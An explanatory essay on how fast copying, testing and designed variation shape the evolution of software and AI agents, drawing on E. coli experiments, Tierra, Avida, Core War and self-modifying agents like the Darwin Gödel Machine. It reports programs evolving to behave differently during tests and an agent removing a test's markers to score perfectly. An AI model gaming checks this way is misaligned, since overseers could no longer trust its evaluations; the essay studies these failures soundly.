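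Software is normally a long way from this limit. A one-megabyte program has eight million bits. With a 5% advantage over its mutants, it could tolerate about one bit in 160 million being copied wrongly. Computers copy far more accurately than that, so software has to get its variation from deliberate changes.

Deliberate changes can also go wrong. If an agent rewrites itself in every generation, the chance that a rewrite preserves what worked replaces (1 − u)^L in Eigen's condition. An agent that leaves 5% more copies than its damaged offspring would need over 95% of its rewrites to preserve what worked. A developer can avoid this problem by saving the original and returning to it when later versions get worse. In an ecosystem scenario, no one keeps such a backup on purpose, although unmodified copies might survive by chance.

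### Testing takes longer than copying

Copying a prompt takes a fraction of a second, but selection can't favor one prompt over another until they have produced different results. A generation therefore lasts at least as long as the test or competition that produces those results.

The table applies this to the variant with the 5% advantage, assuming that copying is instantaneous and that each test runs once per generation. The three-day competition comes from a laboratory experiment on *E. coli*, and the other test times are round numbers chosen for illustration.

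| What decides which variants to copy | Length of one test | Time for 370 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt gets the right answer to a sum | 5 seconds | half an hour |
| Whether a program passes an automatic check | 1 minute | 6 hours |
| Whether an agent completes a long programming task | 4 hours | 2 months |
| Which of two bacterial strains outgrows the other | 3 days | 3 years |
| Whether customers renew a monthly subscription | 1 month | 30 years |

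Testing is fast for traits that a computer can check by itself, such as whether code runs, how much memory it uses, or whether a calculation is correct. Tests that depend on people, living cells or physical objects have to wait for them. It takes a month to find out whether an agent can stay on a machine for a month without the owner noticing, however fast the chips are.

Checking a result can take a good part of the total time, even when a computer can do it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Lo and Zhao report that the search took about 88 hours. Translating the result into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and verifying it took another 17 hours, about a sixth of the total. Mathematics is among the easiest subjects to check this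 way, while a proposed drug would need months or years of trials.

More computers shorten some tests but not others. A developer can test an agent on 400 short tasks at once by using 400 machines, but a task that takes an agent a week will still take a week however many agents attempt it.

A developer can also shorten each generation by testing less. Shorter tests are less reliable, which lowers h² in the breeder's equation, but they can still produce faster progress. Suppose the true success rates of a population of agents have an average of 50% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. On a test of 25 tasks, luck adds noise with a standard deviation of ten points, so only a fifth of the variance in scores reflects real differences and h² is 0.2. On a test of 400 tasks, the noise falls to 2.5 points and h² rises to 0.8. If the developer copies the top-scoring fifth each time, the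 population gains about three points per generation with the short test and six with the long one. Since the long test takes 16 times as long, the short test gives eight times as much progress per hour, as long as new variation keeps arriving.

This advantage of fast generations means that an unreliable test doesn't have to slow evolution down. But it works only if the short test measures the same ability as the long one, because one-minute tests, however many are run, can't select for behaviour that takes a week to appear.

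Copying speed is the one trait that needs no test beyond copying itself. A variant that makes its next copy in 20 minutes instead of 21 gains on its rivals from the first generation. If no one sets the selection criteria, variants that copy faster or need less memory can spread at the full speed of replication, while abilities that take longer to bring benefits spread more slowly. Without a breeder, fast evolution would probably favour better copiers long before it favoured better scientists or strategists.

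### More than 82,000 generations of *E. coli*

The best evidence of what many fast generations can achieve comes from bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski filled 12 flasks with nearly identical *E. coli* and let them evolve under the same conditions. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, use up the glucose and stop growing until the next transfer. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, so the average generation lasts 3.6 hours, although *E. coli* can divide in 20 minutes. The food supply and the transfer schedule limit the number of generations per day, as testing would for many AI systems.

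The experiment moved from Michigan State University to the University of Texas in 2022 and has since returned. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that it resumed in Michigan at generation 82,000 in September 2025, and that the team had frozen samples from generation 82,500 by late November. People had done more than 12,000 daily transfers by the start of 2025, and one laboratory manager, Neerja Hajela, had done 4,349 of them.

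Texas Scientist's *A 75,000–Generation Contrast* compares the bacteria after 75,000 generations with people separated from their ancestors by 1.5 million years. The comparison is fair as a count of generations, but that count doesn't measure how much a population has changed.

#### Fitness keeps rising, but more and more slowly

To measure fitness, the researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain, let them compete and compare their growth rates. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that twenty years earlier a biologist might have expected the populations to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations. Instead they kept improving. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. One levels off at about 1.7 times the fitness of the ancestor. The other, a power law, keeps rising without limit:

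w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Here w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The power law fitted better. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested both curves on later generations. The differences had become too small to see in a few trials, so they ran more than 1,100 three-day competitions using nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the curve with a ceiling only 1.3%.

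The gains have nevertheless become very small. According to the power law, fitness rose by 26% of the ancestor's level in the first 2,000 generations, but by about half a percent of that level in the 2,000 before generation 60,000. Generations were as short as before, but the average gain per generation was less than a fortieth as large.

The same formula suggests that in a constant environment, faster reproduction brings much less than a proportional gain in fitness. If the bacteria had reproduced ten times as fast, they would have gone through 600,000 generations in the time they took to complete 60,000. Their fitness would have been roughly 2.15 times the ancestor's instead of 1.72, an increase of about a quarter. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. If the environment changed, new improvements would become possible, and a faster population would find them sooner.

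*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model in which two effects cause this slowdown. One is clonal interference, where useful mutations in separate lineages compete with each other. The other is diminishing returns, where the same useful mutation gives a smaller advantage to bacteria that are already fit. Both could affect software, but clonal interference is especially strong in the experiment. Lenski notes that the bacteria reproduce asexually and exchange no genes, so improvements in separate lineages can't combine.

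The experiment also shows that less accurate copying can speed up adaptation. Several populations evolved much higher mutation rates and adapted faster than the rest, as Wiser and colleagues' model had predicted. Their mutation rates were still far below Eigen's threshold. IFLScience quotes the researchers' estimate that a hundredfold increase in the mutation rate still leaves most offspring without a mutation and reduces fitness by only about 1% in the short term.

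#### One new way to eat

The flasks also contain citrate, a source of carbon that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. There are about 12 molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose, so a population able to eat it would have far more food. For over 30,000 generations none could, although billions of mutations had occurred in each population. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported that one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability by generation 31,500. In 2024, at generation 80,000, the other eleven still couldn't use citrate.

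The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell. The first step was an accidental duplication that put a copy of this gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. Further mutations improved their ability to use citrate, and by generation 33,000 the citrate eaters dominated their flask.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why this had taken so long. They inserted the switched-on citrate gene into the original ancestor and 23 later strains. It gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest difference they could measure, so switching on the gene may have been slightly useful from the beginning. But bacteria with mutations that improved their use of glucose would have outcompeted any that had only the switched-on gene. Some of those glucose mutations then made the gene harmful.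 It reduced fitness in 11 of the 23 later strains, and by more than 20% in five of them. The switched-on gene succeeded only after later mutations had removed the harm and the competition had slowed down.

Rapid adaptation had delayed the evolution of an ability to use the largest unused source of food in the flask. Selection favoured whatever helped most at the time, and for thousands of generations this made some lineages less likely to evolve that ability. With more generations per day, it would have evolved sooner in calendar time, but the same competition would still have hindered it.

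The long wait was partly due to the experiment's design. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, published in *The Scientist*, Taylor described how other researchers got *E. coli* to use citrate much sooner. They selected for citrate use directly, so bacteria with a weak version of the ability no longer had to compete with others that were better at using glucose.

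## What has happened when programs were left to evolve?

Lenski's team needed nearly four years to take *E. coli* through 9,000 generations. Self-copying programs could go through as many in about two days on the computers of 1990. Researchers have since run several such programs for thousands of generations, and these runs are the closest thing to a direct test of what evolution achieves at the speed of a computer.

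### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes how he placed one program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. This ancestor calculated its own length, reserved a free block of memory and copied itself there, one instruction at a time. The copy then received its own share of processor time and did the same. Once the memory was 80% full, Tierra began deleting programs, mainly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Variation came from random changes, including about one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

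Ray used a simulated machine partly for safety, because programs evolving in a real computer's code might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. Random changes also break nearly all real machine code, as Farmer and Belin had noted of computer viruses. Ray therefore gave Tierra a language of only 32 instructions, in which programs find code by matching short patterns instead of using exact addresses.

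A full memory held about 375 ancestors, and each used 813 instructions to copy itself, so a generation took roughly 300,000 instructions. Ray's larger computers executed about a million instructions a minute and could run a generation in about 18 seconds.

Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions, or perhaps a dozen generations. In one case, a single flipped bit turned a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring lacked the code for copying. They could still reproduce, because Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. The parasites took less computation to copy than their hosts and spread until hosts became scarce. Then most parasites could no longer find copying code nearby, and the hosts recovered.

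Later, 79-instruction programs evolved that resisted these parasites, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that could evade the resistance. Other programs used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves, and drove the parasites to extinction. Some of the programs that took over had 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to others like them. Then 27-instruction cheaters began to intercept the exchange between neighbours. The smallest program that could copy itself without help had 22 instructions.

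In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts Tierra as a case of evolution without human selection criteria, though one that stayed inside a sandbox. He argues that a desire for dominance must either be programmed or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. Parasitism evolved in Tierra in only about a dozen generations, but a parasite only had to lose half its program and run a neighbour's code, which is much simpler than developing a desire. Ray had more influence on selection than Boudry's description suggests. Small programs had the advantage when Ray's settings gave every program an equal slice of processor time, but when the settings favoured large programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions.

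Ray's longest runs favoured neither small nor large programs. They lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, which took about two days of computing and covered some 9,000 generations. Programs 80-odd instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then programs 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them within another one or two million. After that, long quiet periods alternated with short chaotic ones, but Ray never saw a community settle into a much larger or smaller range of sizes.

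Two of these communities died out. Their programs had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same, so a large share of copies contained errors. Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted", as Eigen's error threshold would predict.

### Avida and the missing steps

Programs in Tierra gained nothing from any ability unrelated to copying. In Avida, a later system, programs can also gain processor time by doing calculations. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how evolution produces an ability that depends on many parts working together (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*).

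Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could copy themselves but not calculate. A program ran faster if it performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The rewards doubled with each level of difficulty. Either of the two easiest functions doubled a program's speed, while the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and marks every position where they agree. The rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions received about 33 million times as much processor time, for its length, as one that performed none. This selection was much stronger than any in Lenski's flasks.

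After about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's pace, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. In one population the researchers traced in detail, the first program to perform EQU was 111 mutational steps from the ancestor. It had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them stopped it from performing EQU. The step just before EQU appeared had cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so a mutation that was very harmful at first was essential to EQU.

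When they then stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations (34%). When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations.

Those 50 populations tried an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that received every reward, because their programs tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. The extra speed did not make up for the missing intermediate rewards. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so even a population running a million times as fast would have tried a negligible fraction of them. Many different programs can perform EQU, but they were evidently too rare to find without those rewards.

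Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the simpler steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, since complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. This is a fair defence of Darwin, but it also means that the populations succeeded because of rewards that people had written, and that fast generations could not substitute for those rewards.

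### Self-copying code from random bytes

Tierra and Avida both started with a program that could already copy itself. Ray recalls that Steen Rasmussen, another artificial-life researcher, wanted copying to emerge spontaneously. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) showed that copying can emerge this way.

Researchers filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated each string as a program in a language with ten instructions. In every round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and separated the halves again, including any changes the halves had made to each other. There was no goal and no reward. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. When the researchers stopped after 128 rounds, this had happened in only three of 1,000 runs, so the copiers were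 rarely there at the start. Switching off random mutation made little difference. The researchers concluded that most self-copying programs arose because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

Members of the same Google team have since revised that conclusion. The original study could detect self-copying programs only after they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that recognises one as soon as it appears, and compared several ways of finding it:

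| How the programs arose | Average number tried before one copied itself |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs rewriting one another in pairs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so the copy has to go 64 bytes away. Rewriting in pairs did better than the crudest random search but much worse than random searches with a better mixture of bytes. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions, as an earlier hint of this, that the computer scientist John Koza had found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search. A self-copying program can therefore appear without interaction, though it still needs interaction to spread. The better mixture also made the search about 300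 times as efficient without a faster computer, by changing which variants the computer tried.

A successful copier spread exponentially when any two programs could meet. On a grid where programs met only their neighbours, the time it needed to take over grew with the width of the grid, so in a large population it took over much more slowly than it did when any two could meet.

The programming language also affected whether self-copying programs appeared. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write by hand was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant in which a copier needed only 25 bytes, but none appeared there either.

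### Meeting the target and missing the point

Most people who use evolution in computing have a specific goal. They write a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate, and let the computer breed from the highest scorers. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 stories of the results in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They compare the process to a genie that grants wishes too literally, because a candidate can score well without doing what the programmer wanted.

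The computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk. Some evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over. In another project, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and scored each version by whether the numbers it returned were in order. One version always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

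Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, had a problem closer to the worries about AI when he tried to prevent programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test always supplied the same input numbers, and programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. Ofria then made the test inputs random, like those in the main population. Programs evolved to sometimes skip the calculations that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance and copied quickly afterwards. He solved the problem only by monitoring copying rates in the main population instead of in a separate test.

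The test deleted every fast copier except those that happened to copy slowly while it was running. The survivors' descendants filled the population, though none of the programs was aware of the test. A breeder who relies on a test that differs from normal conditions therefore selects for programs that behave differently during the test, and with short generations this can happen before anyone looks at the results. The collection can't show how common such failures are, since researchers chose the most surprising stories from 90 submissions.

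### Why novelty levelled off

Computers have become much faster since Ray's experiments. In one of their Forth experiments, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran three billion instructions a second, about 180,000 times the rate of Ray's larger machines. The instructions are not strictly comparable, but at that rate his two-day run would take about a second. Self-copying programs that could fill the whole memory usually appeared after about a minute. They kept changing but remained broadly similar, and the shortest ones hardly changed. Programs for the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s, did somewhat better, as a more capable copier that used the chip's own instructions for moving blocks of memory often replaced an earlier kind.

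In these systems, speed brought the early innovations sooner but did not keep innovation going. One possible reason is that their environments offered too little to adapt to. Ray described Tierra's physical environment as quite simple, with uniform memory and evenly shared processor time. He hoped that the programs would become a richer environment for one another, and the parasites show that to some extent they did. In one trial without mutation, he put 20 sizes of host program together and only eight survived. When he repeated the trial with a parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after a slightly longer run. But the arms race between parasites and hosts was still about copying. Avida's environment rewarded only nine functions. In the population that the researchers traced, the winning lineage performed all nine by step 306 of 344, and after that it could gain only by copying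 itself more efficiently.

Another explanation is that the languages were too limited. Ray thought his own instruction set was "certainly not very powerful". But languages such as SUBLEQ can in principle express any computation, so the problem is that turning one useful program into another takes too many changes, which can make evolution nearly impossible.

The populations were also small. Tierra held a few hundred programs and Avida 3,600, while each of Lenski's flasks holds several hundred million bacteria by the end of the day. Larger populations find useful mutations sooner, but a tenfold increase would not have been enough for the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU to evolve it. The bacteria's gains also slowed despite their numbers.

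The case for poor environments is the strongest, because only the Avida experiment changed the rewards and kept everything else the same. The evidence on languages comes mostly from comparing different systems, and nobody has run Tierra with a population the size of a bacterial culture.

### Language models and Core War

A language model can supply better variants than random mutation, because it has learned what working code looks like. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tried this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a small memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, to write and modify warriors, and battles determined which modifications survived.

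In the simplest version, the system evolved warriors against one human-written opponent at a time, with 1,000 attempts for each of 294 opponents. Without evolution, a warrior written by the model beat 1.7% of the human-written warriors on average. After evolution, 96.3% of the human-written warriors lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of them. Most evolved warriors had adapted to the opponent they evolved against and were weak against others, much as Ofria's programs had adapted to his test.

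The researchers then let the set of opponents grow. In each round, the system evolved a new warrior to defeat the winners of earlier rounds, then added it to the set. They ran this 96 times from different starting warriors. Over the rounds, the warriors did better against human-written opponents they had never faced, and one of the best beat about 80% of them.

Their behaviour also changed less and less from round to round. Warriors from separate runs came to perform more alike, although their code remained as varied. The slowdown followed a logarithmic curve, so change would become very slow without stopping, rather like the fitness gains of Lenski's bacteria.

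Part of this comes from the design, because when a warrior has to fight every earlier winner, each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the competition and the task changes less every time. Using only the latest winner as the opponent avoids this, but it produced many more cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The growing list of opponents doesn't easily explain why separate runs became more alike. Kumar and colleagues think warriors were drifting towards a single general-purpose strategy, although the effect is weak and shows up only across many runs.

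The warriors' evolution therefore still levelled off when a language model supplied the variants, at least in this game. A more capable model might go further, but larger models brought no significant improvement in the researchers' preliminary trials. The researchers suggest letting many warriors evolve together in a shared environment. Every opponent would then keep changing, which could show whether the slowdown comes from the growing list of old winners or from the game itself.

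## What changes when new variants are designed, not random?

In Core War, a language model wrote working programs from the start, whereas Tierra and Avida depended on chance mutations to produce working variants. The programs still changed less each round. But the language model itself stayed the same, and only the programs it wrote competed. Reading (b) instead concerns systems that design their own changes and pass them on, which should let a population change more in each generation than random variation and selection allow.

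### Three departures from genetic inheritance

A blacksmith's children don't inherit his strong arms, because exercise changes his muscles and not the DNA in his sperm. But an AI agent can write to the same files that someone later copies, so its changes can reach the next generation. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and changes its own tools while it works on a programming task. A later agent benefits from those tools only if someone saves them and gives them to it.

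AI lineages could also take working parts from one another. Müller and colleagues expect a kind of plug-and-play evolution, like that of bacteria. As Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains, bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by copying genes that quite different bacteria have already evolved, instead of waiting for the right mutation. For example, a population that would wait 1,000 generations for a useful change, and 230 more for it to spread, needs only the 230 if the part already exists elsewhere and an agent can find it.

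Genes work in unrelated bacteria because nearly all living things read DNA in the same way. Software parts also follow common standards, so an agent can often install a published code library or copy another agent's search tool. A model's weights are much harder to transplant because each one works only in combination with billions of others. A block cut from one model would probably be useless in a model with a different design. The plug-and-play argument is therefore stronger for an agent's code than for its model.

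The remaining difference from biological evolution is that variants can be designed using knowledge of what works. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an earlier method, Evolution through Large Models, that used language models trained on code as "intelligent mutation operators". Such a model can write several lines of code that are useful only together. In Avida, random changes never produced the function EQU without rewards for simpler functions. A model trained on similar functions could write EQU in one step. When nobody has written anything similar, the model's proposals are closer to guesses.

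### A model of three kinds of evolution

Lo and Zhao put numbers on these advantages in a mathematical model from November 2026. The individuals in their population choose between two actions, each of which succeeds in only one of two states of the environment. Plants make this easier to picture. Suppose that seeds on high ground survive only in wet years and seeds on low ground only in dry years. A lineage inherits *f*, the fraction of its seeds that land on high ground, and each surviving seed leaves *m* offspring. If a year is wet with probability *p*, the average logarithmic growth of the lineage per generation is

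I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Growth is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage with all its seeds on high ground would do better in wet years but die out in the first dry one. Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong *f*:

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Information theorists use the same formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another.

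Suppose that wet years become more common, so that the best value of *f* moves from 0.5 to 0.7. A lineage still at 0.5 has a regret (Δ in Lo and Zhao's notation) of 0.082, which means it leaves about 8% fewer descendants per generation than a lineage at 0.7. At the start, a few individuals are at 0.7 and everyone else is at 0.5.

Under Darwinian evolution, individuals don't change their behaviour, so the adapted lineage has to replace the majority. In the long run, the population's regret shrinks at a rate of 2Δ, or 0.16 per generation. The factor of two is there because regret near the optimum is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from it. But if only one individual in a million is adapted at first, its lineage needs ln(1,000,000)/0.082, or about 168 generations, to make up half the population, and regret hardly falls for most of that time.

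Under Lamarckian evolution, the majority also learns. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap and passes on the result. If λ is 0.2, the majority's *f* rises from 0.5 to 0.54, then to 0.572. Regret shrinks at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ), which is 0.45 here, compared with 0.16 for selection alone. After 11 generations, 99% of the regret is gone, even if no individual was adapted at the start.

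Price's equation helps explain the difference. Learning makes its transmission term large, while its selection term fades because both lineages soon leave nearly the same number of descendants. The long-run rate then depends only on how well the population learns, which is the best theoretical support for reading (b).

Learning raises the long-run rate only if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 8% in this example. When λ is 5%, the long-run rate is only 0.10, because the learners become good enough to avoid replacement and then take a long time to close the rest of the gap. They would still lose 99% of their regret in under 50 generations, long before a one-in-a-million variant could make a difference.

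Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning step. In each generation, the agent produces *n* variants of its behaviour, and it can choose how large *n* is. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, somewhere between zero and ρ, and an evaluator picks the one closest to the optimum. The rate becomes

−2 log(1 − λ) + 2Gₙ(ρ), where Gₙ(ρ) = E[−log(1 − ρU*)]

Here E means the average, and U* is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. The table continues the example with λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5.

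| Kind of evolution | Long-run rate | Regret left after each further generation |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.16 | 85% |
| Lamarckian | 0.45 | 64% |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 1.06 | 35% |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 1.66 | 19% |
| Agent-directed, unlimited variants | 1.83 | 16% |

Lo and Zhao also ran simulations in which the optimum moved from 0.4 to 0.6, one individual in 10,000 was already adapted and λ was 0.1. Selection alone took 145 generations on average to cut regret to 1% of its initial value. Inherited learning reduced this to 22 generations, and adding a search reduced it further, to 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with ten.

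These figures are in generations, not hours. Since 145 is about 23 times 6.2, designed generations could last up to 23 times as long as random ones before the advantage disappeared. A language model needs seconds or minutes to write a change, while a program like Ray's can flip a bit almost instantly. Random change might therefore be faster overall if a test takes milliseconds, but if testing takes hours either way, a few minutes of design make little difference.

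#### More search has a ceiling

The value of extra variants depends on ρ, the largest share of the gap to the optimum that one attempt can close. If ρ is 1, a lucky attempt can close the whole gap, and the gain from search grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants. Ten thousand variants then add 19.6 to the rate, enough to remove nearly all the regret in one generation. If ρ is 0.1, no number of variants adds more than 0.21, so ten thousand agents working in parallel can't do much about a problem that takes many steps in sequence.

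Lo and Zhao also calculated how much searching is worthwhile. In one of their examples, λ is 0.1 and each variant costs a twentieth as much as a generation of learning. The total cost is lowest with nine variants when ρ is 1, five when ρ is 0.5 and three when ρ is 0.2. When ρ is 0.005, it is lowest with no search at all. An agent that minimises its costs may therefore search least on the hardest problems.

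#### Faster progress towards the wrong target

So far, the evaluator has steered the agent towards the best value. Suppose instead that it steers the agent towards 0.6 when the best value is 0.7. Measured against 0.6, progress is exactly as fast as before, and more variants still speed it up. But the lineage's true regret falls from 0.082 to 0.022 and stays there. If the evaluator's target were 0.3, true regret would rise to 0.34, about four times its initial value, while the evaluator's scores kept improving.

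Selection in the real environment can still correct the population eventually, because the adapted lineage, at 0.7, leaves more descendants. This takes longer when the evaluator is nearly right, because the rival lineages, at 0.6, are only slightly worse. A lineage that starts as one in a million would then need about 640 generations to make up half the population, instead of 168.

Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent was tested for falsely claiming to have used a tool. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on. Ofria and other breeders of programs had met similar failures before. Even a test that hasn't been tampered with can miss some failures. Müller and colleagues point out that people can judge very complex systems only by their behaviour, so rare catastrophic failures may go unnoticed. An agent that fails disastrously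 on one task in 10,000 has a 96% chance of completing a test of 400 tasks without such a failure.

#### What the model takes for granted

Some of the model's assumptions favour design. It has no mutation, so Darwinian evolution can never find a behaviour that was absent at the start. Learning and search always move towards the target, although by an uncertain distance, and an outside evaluator always recognises the best variant. Under these assumptions, a lineage that never moves away from the target will beat one that can't change, provided it learns fast enough.

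Another assumption could instead make the model's rates too low. The model holds the learning fraction λ and the reach ρ constant, so an agent that gets better at its task never gets better at improving itself. If agents did get better at improving themselves, adaptation could speed up from one generation to the next. Experiments with real agents are needed to test whether either set of assumptions holds in practice.

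### Agents that rewrite their own code

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for practical AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They began with one simple programming agent that could run commands and edit files. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed.

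At each step, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent then attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more tasks, and the strongest agents get another 140. The system discards agents that can no longer edit code and keeps the rest, including those that score worse than their parents.

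After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems in real software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes ranged from small conveniences, such as viewing selected lines instead of a whole file, to new ways of working, such as making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

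The improvements also helped with models that weren't used in the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. So the improvements were useful beyond a single test, and they were in code that anyone could copy.

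Zhang and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed. In one version, every change had to build on the latest working agent. A bad change made later improvements harder, because there was no archive of alternatives to return to. In another, the original agent wrote all the changes, however good its descendants had become, and progress soon tapered off. The full system did better than both, so the agents benefited from designing their own changes but still needed selection among the results. Two of the changes that led to the best agent lowered the score, which would be impossible in Lo and Zhao's model. The researchers did not try random edits, so they couldn't measure how much faster design was than chance, although random edits to ordinary code would rarely have worked.

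The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per agent. It produced 80 agents, an average of one every 4.2 hours. Two were in progress at any time, so each took about 8.4 hours to write and test. In that time, *E. coli* could divide 25 times in ideal conditions, but the bacteria would hardly have changed. One designed generation can add a whole new tool, which fits reading (b), though the pace is much slower than the speed of copying suggests.

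#### Stronger successors

Later systems have reached much higher scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and that Liu and colleagues reached 78.3%, with 93.3% on Polyglot. Liu and colleagues' result is the strongest published among the descendants of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the paper describes. However, they used a more recent language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so an unknown part of the gain came from the model and not from the agents' redesign of themselves.

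Some successors also change what the system inherits or how it selects agents. Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine takes into account how well all of an agent's descendants perform, because a good programmer is not necessarily good at producing better programmers. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience across lineages, which is a form of horizontal transfer. Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This self-editing goes a step further towards agents directing their own evolution than the Darwin Gödel Machine, where people had fixed the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents.

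In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluator evolves too. A run on mathematical proofs produces an agent that writes proofs and another that grades them, and a run on scientific papers produces a writer and reviewers. Evolving the evaluator might keep the test from becoming too easy, but it also gives up the fixed outside evaluator that Lo and Zhao assume. By contrast, AIDE², another self-modifying agent, keeps a change only after a hidden evaluation.

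### AlphaEvolve and the work of choosing a goal

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the same method to improve programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main components, a language model that changes some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that a human programmer first writes the instructions and a starting program. AlphaEvolve then compiles and tests each new version and returns only the top-ranked correct programs to the population. To keep the population diverse, it can divide programs into separate "islands" or reserve places for programs of different lengths and complexity.

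The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications such as scheduling work in data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication and designing circuits. Other groups can now do similar work. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

Deciding what to ask for can be the slow part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Many details of the problem became clear only once the experiments were running. Designed variation had removed much of the wait for a useful program, but people still had to define, at human speed, what counted as useful.

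### How much faster is human culture?

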